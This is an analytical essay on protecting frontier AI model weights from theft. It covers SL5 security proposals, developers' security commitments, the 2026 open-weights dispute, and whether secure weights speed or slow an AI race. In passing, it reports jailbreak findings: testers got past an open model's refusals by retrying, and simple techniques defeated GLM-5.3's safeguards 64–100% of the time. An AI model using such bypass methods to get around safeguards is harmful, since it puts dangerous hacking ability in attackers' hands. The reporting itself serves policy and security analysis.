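| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights in "enclaves", each within a single facility | Large transfers must travel on encrypted drives |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms modelled on those for secret intelligence, without wireless devices and normally without windows | Construction has to begin years ahead |
| Chips | Chips that protect weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or attacks the hardware | Current commercial chips fall short |
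| Staff | Five tiers of vetting; two authorised people present at all times in secure areas | Companies can't run full government clearances |
| Incoming data | Quarantine and screening for hidden attacks on AI models | Nobody can yet detect these reliably |

A model on an isolated network can't answer customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit because they mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more doing in-house research than serving the public. Their draft is therefore a plan for protecting research models, and a company would still need a separate arrangement for its products.

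The enclaves would change how researchers work, because anything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and research into how the model works internally, would have to run inside one. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so an engineer couldn't log in and try out a small change. To limit the damage to research, the draft lets AI models run experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves, where code doesn't need a full human review.

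Training one model across several sites could become impractical, which would be a serious problem for a developer that has spread its chips over several regions to find enough electricity. Suppose two sites each hold a trillion weights and need to exchange updates of two bytes per weight, or two terabytes. At the earlier example's limit of one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 23 days, whereas developers normally want to exchange updates many times an hour. A courier could carry a drive between the sites once a day, which Thiergart and colleagues mention as a speculative possibility.

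The chips themselves need to change. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's main processor to protect data in memory, and commercial chipmakers don't plan for physical attacks. Even a chip that ran only authorised operations could leak weights if an attacker combined those operations in certain ways. Developers have to request security features while the chipmaker is still designing the product, because the features take years to develop.

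Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, whether anyone can screen incoming data reliably, and whether even doubly encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. This version of their work contains no measures specific to misaligned models, although many of its defences against states would help against such models.

The draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development, and RAND wrote in 2024 that investment had to start immediately. But Thiergart and colleagues also note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. If those forecasts are right, the models that most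 need SL5 could exist before the buildings and chips needed to protect them.

### Why developers buy too little security

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access to information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures can slow model development, which hurts the developer, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

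Suppose strong security would cost a developer $2 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and would cut the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the security saves it an average of $1 billion a year, so it isn't worth buying. If the theft would cost everyone else a further $90 billion, the same security is worth $10 billion a year to society as a whole. (All these figures are invented.)

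The losses to others are plausible. US officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects financial systems, communications and national-security information. If a foreign state stole that software, or a model that could recreate it, banks and government agencies would suffer far more than the company it was stolen from.

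Fines could in theory make the developer care about those losses. In the example, a fine of $10 billion for each theft would be just enough to make the security worth its price. But if only one theft in ten were detected, the fine would have to be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the company. Penalties work poorly when thefts go undetected, so it makes more sense to check a developer's defences beforehand.

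### What the companies have promised

Several developers have published policies for strengthening security as their models become more dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has tracked these policies, argues that the policies do not amount to a plan for securing the weights that matter most. Google DeepMind's framework, as Stein-Perlman read it, called for roughly SL4 only once models had more or less replaced people in AI research, and roughly SL3 slightly before that. The company described these measures as recommendations, gave few details and offered outsiders no way to hold the company to its recommendations.

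The timing is a serious weakness even if the company does everything it describes. A state would gain a great deal from a model that could do most AI research with some human help, and SL3 is not designed to stop a state from stealing it.

Anthropic's policy was firmer, but the company narrowed it at a convenient time. ASL-3 was originally supposed to stop employees, among others, from stealing the weights. In May 2025, shortly before Claude Opus 4 became the first model covered by the standard, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal them.

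The company's approach has some merit. It kept controls that hinder insiders, such as approval by a second employee, and makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also says openly that it can't yet stop the best-placed insiders. If it had kept the old wording but couldn't live up to it, the promise would have looked better without making the weights any safer.

But a company that can revise its standard just before having to meet it isn't really bound by it. Writing about safety thresholds in general, the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers should sometimes be able to relax their rules, but that the bar should be much higher when a pending event gives them a reason to. thezvi also complains that Anthropic's weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3".

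Anthropic's next promise is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security before its models reach its threshold for automating AI research. The projects would explore unusual ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. The company could keep this promise without reaching SL4, because a completed project can still fail. However, Anthropic names preventing theft and sabotage as one of four areas where it must improve quickly and dramatically.

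### Who could make up the difference

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". A binding rule would address the losses that fall on others and, as Aschenbrenner argued, keep careful developers from falling behind their American rivals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a minimum standard of security that could withstand at least OC4 operations, the routine operations of leading states. The standard would explicitly cover models that developers use only internally, which the article says most companies' policies fail to address.

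No developer is known to meet that minimum, so an immediate requirement would either shut down frontier development or go unenforced. Lawmakers would need to set deadlines some years ahead and require steady progress towards them. War on the Rocks (2025) suggests leaving low-risk models alone and, at the intermediate level, imposing transparency, safety tests and state-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights. This would spare small developers, for whom the fixed cost of a shielded building could be ruinous.

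Governments could subsidize security instead. In the earlier example, a subsidy of just over $1 billion a year would persuade the developer to buy security worth $10 billion to society. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying to protect the property of some of the world's most valuable companies, especially when those companies would have bought some of that security anyway. The objection is weaker for things that every developer needs and none wants to fund alone, such as secure chip designs and research into screening data.

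Developers can't buy everything SL5 requires. For example, a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign spy agency. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with developers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* makes a similar case and warns that China might plant a hidden flaw in a model intended for American defence or infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts, information-sharing agreements and new legislation as ways to get government help.

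Government help with security can give the state influence over an AI company. If the state handles security clearances for the company's staff, it gains a say in whom the company employs, and if it guards the weights, it may come to expect a say in how they are used. This matters less to people who see AI mainly as a contest between countries than to those who also fear the concentration of power at home. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a public-private partnership but acknowledges that government involvement carries risks.

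Developers could also agree on a shared standard without waiting for a law. They have already helped to write the SL5 draft, and if they all adopted it, none would fall behind the others by following it. But each would still be tempted to delay the most disruptive measures, and its rivals would struggle to notice. Neither a voluntary standard nor an American law would slow developers in China.

These remedies suit different levels. A legal duty makes the most sense for SL3, which companies can reach largely with their own money, and later for SL4. SL5 needs both a legal duty and public help, because companies can't reach it alone and, without the duty, would be free to ignore the help.

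### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Sceptics think the effort may be wasted because a determined state will get in anyway. According to The Cipher Brief, recent Chinese operations have breached Microsoft and the State Department, and the security company CrowdStrike found that China-related activity rose by 150% in 2024. The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US agencies. The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If those agencies can't protect their own networks, it is hard to see how a young technology company could do better, or how much the government could teach it.

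Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, replies that weights are easier to defend than most targets, and there are good reasons to agree. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights directly, whereas an agency's email has to reach thousands of people. A spy can profit from a single email, but part of a weights file is of little use without the rest. A developer can also limit outgoing data in a way that no organisation could with its email. Break-ins at ordinary networks are therefore weaker evidence about the security of weights than they first appear, although they do show that the attackers are skilled and persistent.

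The value of better security depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cuts the chance that any one attempt succeeds from 50% to 10%. If a state makes four independent attempts while a model is still worth stealing, its chance of getting the weights falls from 94% to 34%. If it makes twenty, the chance is still 88% even with the better security. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger if a state can easily keep trying, and Brundage's is stronger if the developer detects failed attempts and fixes the vulnerability each time.

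Time is on the defender's side in one respect. Since a stolen model may stay ahead of what the thief could otherwise get for only a matter of months, security that delays a theft by a year has done most of its job, even if the state eventually succeeds. (Biological weapons are an exception, because that danger lasts.)

Other sceptics accept that strong security could work but think it would slow development too much. A developer that is six months ahead gains nothing by protecting its lead with measures that set it back eight months. Nobody knows how much SL5 would slow research, because nobody has built it, but the slowdown probably depends on how much of the work people still do themselves. Engineers would find signed code and isolated rooms maddening, but these measures might hardly slow AI models that run experiments inside the secure network.

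The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid this choice for now. It wants developers to start early on the buildings, chips and vetting systems, but to turn on the full restrictions only when a model justifies them, within six months of deciding to. Early on, developers would then mostly spend money rather than lose speed, which should make preparation acceptable to people who disagree about whether SL5 will ever be worth using. The six-month delay is the plan's weak point, because a developer that waited until it had a model capable of automating research would leave that model exposed for up to six months. To avoid this, it would have to decide earlier, based on a forecast, while its competitors were still working at full speed.

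## Whether securing weights means restricting open release

American developers are considering spending billions of dollars to protect their model weights from spies, while other companies release theirs for free. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several rankings.

All three camps argue that a stolen model is dangerous because the thief can remove its safeguards, use it unobserved and keep it forever. Someone who downloads a published model can do all of that too, so publishing a model should be at least as dangerous as losing an equally capable one to a thief. It may be worse, since a spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while gangs and terrorists can download a published one. Anyone who wants a law against careless storage therefore seems committed to a law against deliberate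 publication, and most of the AI industry opposes such a law.

The facts behind this argument are hard to dispute. In tests described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and had similar experiences with earlier open models.

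### Differences between theft and publication

The most obvious difference between open release and theft is that the owner agreed to the release. This explains why theft is a crime, but the owner's consent does little for other people's safety. If a gang uses a model to help encrypt a hospital's records, the harm to the hospital is the same whether the gang downloaded the model lawfully or stole it.

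Consent matters indirectly, because a developer can choose which models to publish and when. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights at first to finish safety work. A thief would take the most capable model available without waiting for that work. Published models should be less dangerous on average than stolen ones if developers choose well. Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, which suggests that developers don't always do so.

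Open release also helps people who would gain nothing from a theft. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The closed models' safeguards got in the way, because the analysis involved real attack commands and their developers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

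Cost is another benefit. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task on tasks that it and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could both solve every time, while Opus cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 in a similar comparison with Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50. (Attackers enjoy the same discount.)

Defenders don't always need open models, though. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A better model may also help software makers write fixes sooner, but users are still exposed until they receive them. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. According to *Open-weight models*, it turned them into working attacks on six releases of the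 browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Thieves can also take models that nobody can download or rent. This is the most convincing reason for treating theft and publication differently, but it applies only to some thefts. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that the added risk from publishing a model depends on what people can already get, which differs between a state and a small group. The same test applies to stolen models. The theft of a model worse than one already on the internet deprives the owner of some property but leaves the public hardly less safe, while the theft of a research model a year ahead of every published one could add enormous risk.

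These differences justify guarding unpublished weights without banning open models, but they don't justify letting a company publish any model it likes. If a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, the owner's consent and the low price would do little to offset the danger of publishing it.

### How lawmakers have avoided the problem

Under California's SB 53, a developer must explain how it protects a model's weights only until it publishes them. The FRONTIER Act makes the same exception by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

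The European Union's code of practice requires a company that signs it to protect a model's weights until the company publishes or securely deletes them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one people can already download. This exemption writes the added-risk test into the code, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

Moonshot's next major release shows how the first of these rules would work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company began selling access to the model on October 23, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. A signatory of the code in that position would have had to guard the weights for twelve days and could then have stopped. Guarding the weights until release lets the developer change its mind about publishing them if late tests find something alarming.

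In the United States, the Biden administration drew a similar line in January 2025, when it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorted countries into three tiers, with eighteen close allies at the top. The rule did not cover open models, so a company might have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign data centre but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

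According to Just Security, the fight over an earlier California bill helps explain why the rule left open models alone. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who later sponsored SB 53, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Developers can't shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers could still have faced liability for harm from some modified versions of their models. Open-source groups and parts of the industry campaigned hard against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom said he objected because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

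On security, SB 53 requires only disclosure, so the misuse and misalignment camps lost a real security duty along with the parts of the earlier bill that upset open developers. It is hard to say how much the exemption for published weights helped SB 53 pass, because Wiener had also weakened the bill in other ways.

In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader restriction for national-security reasons. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including open models. It has not become law. Just Security objects that controls of this kind would require developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted to download a model, which would destroy the open access that makes it useful. Someone in China could still get a copy through an intermediary.

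Woodward and Rogoyski compare open models with the strong encryption that the United States classified as a munition and tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The comparison works well for weights that are already public, but less well for the decision to publish. Many programmers could write encryption software, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so a government could tell those companies not to publish, at least within its own borders.

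Lawmakers seem to have learned to leave open models alone. SB 53 and the European code did so and took effect, while SB 1047 and Hawley's bill did not and failed. But an exemption doesn't guarantee success. The export rule also exempted open models and was still short-lived. Allies in its middle tier had complained about how it treated them, an issue unrelated to open models.

### The dispute of July 2026

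Kimi K3 strained this compromise. Moonshot announced the model on July 16 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. According to Uren, one independent index ranked it third in the world and another second, although Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed models. It was also cheap, and American companies were already switching to Chinese models to save money.

A recent government order had given the industry reason to take talk of restrictions seriously. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. It restored international access to Fable, with tighter safeguards, on July 1.

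On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several milder measures in 2025. One would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, effectively cutting off American access to their models without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left, and the officials most worried about China had become more vocal.

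The administration then tried to distinguish open publication from theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, praised open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The complaint was about how Moonshot had made Kimi K3, and would have applied even if Moonshot had kept the weights secret.

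AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best closed models achieved the most serious result, running their own code on the target, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was near the top of general rankings but well behind in the skill that most worried security officials, though it could still carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network.

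#### The industry letter

The next day a large group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It eventually had 235 corporate signatories, by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the Linux Foundation.

The signatories argued that open models let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They said competition would spread the gains, and customers who ran models on their own machines could keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The companies also argued that openness helps security, because defenders need models as good as the attackers', outsiders can look for faults in an open model, and a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

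They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control its model after publishing it and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed banning open weights and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach is reasonable for most products but harder to defend for open weights, because the developer can't recall the model after someone demonstrates the harm.

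OpenAI and Google initially stayed out but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. An unnamed source had told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with ideas for banning open models.

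The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing. Almost every company in the dispute stood to gain from the position it took, so motives are a poor guide to who was right.

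#### Amodei's reply

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on Monday, July 27 (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on Anthropic's website.

Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This fear applied whether or not that government published the model, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

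His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would be badly misaligned. He thought open models might pose more risk here, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

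Instead he asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He expected less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, to be exempt. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei and the signatories disagreed most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a likely exception. A capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on hacking, but it has little bearing on viruses, because people can't be immunised as quickly as a server can be patched.

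Amodei's position is less permissive than his rejection of a ban suggests. If a developer must pass a test before releasing a model, a model that fails can't be published. He doesn't say what should happen next. The developer of a closed model could add a classifier, restrict access to trusted customers and try again, but an open developer would have to change the model itself. Amodei mentions new ways of training models in modules that might make this easier. Unless they work well, a rule that treats open and closed models alike will burden open developers more.

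It is still more precise than banning models by country or type of release. A ban on Chinese models would not cover a dangerous American open model, and a ban on all open weights would cover thousands of harmless models.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise proposes testing every model for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and suggests making access to the American market depend on the results. That could influence developers who want American customers. But it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a foreign website to download a model that failed the tests, so it shares some of the weakness Amodei saw in a ban.

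### A divided national-security camp

In early August the White House settled part of the question with a new framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release and left the treatment of Chinese models for later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

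The dispute exposed a division among people who want the United States to stay ahead. Those most concerned about China want to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, because the models might contain hidden backdoors and their success helps Chinese developers. Sacks and his allies see open competition as a source of American strength and fear that restrictions would leave the market to two large closed developers. Amodei is as worried about China as anyone in the first group, but he wants to restrict its access to chips and its use of distillation, and he sees little point in stopping American businesses from using its open models.

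None of them needs to oppose weight security. Sacks can support open models and still think that a company that keeps its weights private should be able to keep spies out. But they would disagree about whether an American company should publish a model well ahead of anything in China. Hawley's bill would have forbidden exporting it to China, while Sacks's arguments would support publishing it.

After the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one way to protect against this. Each American restriction on closed models therefore gives allies another reason to adopt open ones, and most of the best open models are Chinese.

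The insurance may not last. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open models, and thinks Beijing will become uneasy about letting Chinese companies publish ever better hacking tools with removable safeguards. If China stopped releasing open models, they would probably fall further behind closed ones, and stealing a closed model would become more valuable.

### How much time a thief gains

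The lag between open and closed models determines how long a stolen model stays better than those anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

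Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four months on short, specific tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. That was down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

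The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of about four to six months when test questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar material, which would make their models look better than they are. Three months is therefore probably near the low end for general ability.

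Suppose a thief steals a model d months before its public release, and an equally good open model appears L months after that release. The thief has the model d + L months before anyone can download one as good. If the theft happens after the release, d is negative. For L, the table uses Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven.

| Time of theft | Head start in general ability | Head start in hacking |
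|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 1 month | 4 to 5 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Six months before release | 9 months | 12 to 13 months |

The six months in the last row is an assumption. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but there is no good public figure for how much earlier. If a developer never releases a model, the wait for an open equivalent is the time until some company releases an equal model plus the time until an open model matches that one.

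The last row also differs in what the thief gains. An unreleased model has abilities that almost nobody else can use, and for the first six months defenders outside the company can't even rent a model that matches it.

Two recent cases give similar figures. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days later. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its first day would have had about two months before a free model matched its overall score. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected users. It could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and by late September GLM-5.3 could too. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had that rare ability for roughly five months, or longer if they stole it before the announcement.

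An equal overall score doesn't mean equal ability at everything, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. A thief who wanted a particular skill might stay ahead for longer than the table suggests. Raschka's gap of 93 days also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

### What each camp should want

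For someone who fears misuse, these numbers make weight security look modest where a model is already on sale. Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance that a thief steals and spreads such a model by 10 percentage points, and that each such theft would put its hacking ability in criminals' hands 6.5 months early. The security then delays criminals by 0.65 months on average, or about 20 days. Persuading every open developer to wait three months before publishing a comparable model would delay them by three months. (The first two numbers are invented for the example, except that 6.5 is the middle of Barry's range.)

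But such a wait would need China's cooperation. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro four weeks before Amazon published Ergo, which scored lower. An American ban on publishing Ergo would not have kept that level of general ability from anyone. By contrast, the United States can require its own companies to secure their weights, and a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix software, though it helps much less in biology. The misuse camp therefore has good reason to seek tests before publication, in China as well as the United States, with power to stop a model that fails badly.

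The national-security camp can accept the exemptions for now. The leading American developers don't publish their best models, and an open model six months behind those adds little for China, whose own open models are better. The camp has most to lose from the theft of unreleased models. If an American company published one of those, China would gain as much as from a theft, and the camp would have to choose between protecting the American lead and promoting American open models.

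The misalignment camp also has the most reason to care about unreleased models, since people understand their behaviour least. It has mixed feelings about open models. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, needs direct access to weights, and outside researchers can usually get that access only from open models. But if a published model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, no developer can switch off every copy. This camp could support publishing models that people have used and studied for months while opposing the publication of frontier models until tests give some confidence in them.

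All three positions assume that open models will remain less capable than closed ones. If open models caught up completely, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing a closed model already on public sale, and the European code's exemption would cover most such models. Developers would then need to guard only their unreleased models.

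## Whether secure weights slow a race or speed it up

Better weight security could slow a race to build more powerful AI or speed it up. Aschenbrenner treated a secure lead as a safety measure, because a country that is far ahead has time to be careful. But a lead that nobody can steal is also more valuable, so rivals may take more risks to win it.

### A bigger prize for coming first

Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing AI risk and other causes, have argued that security could encourage racing. *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by paying to train one, and only a group willing to give AGI to everyone would build it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so each would have a huge incentive to invest and race.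 Each improvement in security moves the world a little from the first extreme towards the second.

Suppose two rivals are racing to build AGI. Each side values being the only one with AGI at W, both having it at S, and being the only one without it at L. The loser steals the winner's weights with probability q, in which case both have AGI.

- The winner can expect (1 − q)W + qS.
- The loser can expect (1 − q)L + qS.

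The difference, (1 − q)(W − L), is what a side gains by coming first instead of second. S cancels out because a theft leaves both sides in the same position whoever won.

Suppose W is 100, S is 40 and L is 0. If the chance of theft is 0.8, the winner can expect 52 and the loser 32, so coming first is worth 20. If security cuts the chance of theft to 0.2, the winner can expect 88 and the loser 8, so coming first is worth 80.

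If A secures its weights and B doesn't, the loser's chance of theft depends on who won:

| Who has good security | A's gain from coming first | B's gain from coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 20 |
| Only A | 56 | 44 |
| Both sides | 80 | 80 |

In the middle row, B's weights are as easy to steal as before, but B has more than twice as much reason to race, because it can no longer count on stealing AGI if it loses. American security could therefore make China race harder even if China did nothing about its own. This case is fairly realistic, since most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are open and American companies can already copy them. (China might not publish a model that gave it a decisive advantage.)

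### Why companies invest despite weak security

*Hot Take* raises a problem with its own argument. If states can steal AGI as soon as someone builds it, investors should be reluctant to pay for it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Companies also spend heavily on models they give away.

Part of the answer is probably that a theft leaves the winner better off than the thief. The thieves best able to steal from a leading developer are states, which would struggle to sell a stolen American model openly to American customers and may have far fewer chips to run it on. Suppose that after a theft the winner still has 70 and the thief only 15, instead of 40 each. The advantage of coming first is then 64 when the chance of theft is 0.8 and 91 when it is 0.2. Better security therefore raises the incentive to come first by about two-fifths, instead of quadrupling it.

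These numbers are also invented, but they would explain why weak security hasn't deterred investors. They also suggest that stronger security wouldn't attract a large amount of new investment. Investors may also underestimate the risk of theft, in which case reducing it would hardly affect their decisions.

A government might react more strongly to secure weights than an investor would. A company can make money from a model that a foreign army also has, but a military advantage depends on the other side not having the same model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. The risk of theft is one reason the benefits could be smaller than they look, so a government that was sure nobody could steal its AGI would have less reason to doubt them.

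### More time for the leader

An example from an online debate among people concerned about AI safety supports the opposite view. In it, developer X has a model that can do 90% of AI research. At full speed, X would reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in two four-month steps. Its rival Y has a fifth of X's computing power and would need at least 12 months to build a model like X's current one.

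X doesn't know how quickly Y could take the last two steps, so it plans for the worst. If Y steals the weights, X fears that Y could have superintelligence in five months. If Y has to build the model itself, X has at least 12 + 5 = 17 months. With only five months, X might lose even at full speed. With 17, it could go at half speed and still expect to finish first, and it would have time to test its models and negotiate with Y.

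The example's ranges are loose. The five-month figure seems to come from a guess that a step might take X only one month, and so take Y five, but it leaves out the second step. X's own lowest guess was two months a step. At that pace, Y would need at least ten months a step, or 20 for both, and theft would cut X's worst-case margin from 32 months to 20.

X loses 12 months to the theft in either version, but with 20 months left, it could still go at less than half speed. The theft forces X to rush only if Y has more computing power than the example assumes or can use what it has much better.

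The argument also depends on what X does with the extra time. It might use half its computers for safety research, or it might try to gain power over everyone else, especially if it were working in secret. OpenAI's pause after the July break-in shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a scenario in which the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, which then hurries to copy and scale up the model instead of developing new safeguards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves in every game simulating an AI race. The paper describes poor security as one of the most likely causes of a slide into conventional or even nuclear war late in a race. The games are better evidence of which moves occur to people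 than of what governments would do.

### What a thief learns

A state that steals a rival's best model also finds out how good it is. If theft becomes impossible, the state may have to guess, and it may guess too high. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be disastrous, both will speed up. Each then sees the other speeding up and worries more. On this view, it might be safest if the major powers could all access each other's models.

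This fear has historical precedents. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in the 1950s, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

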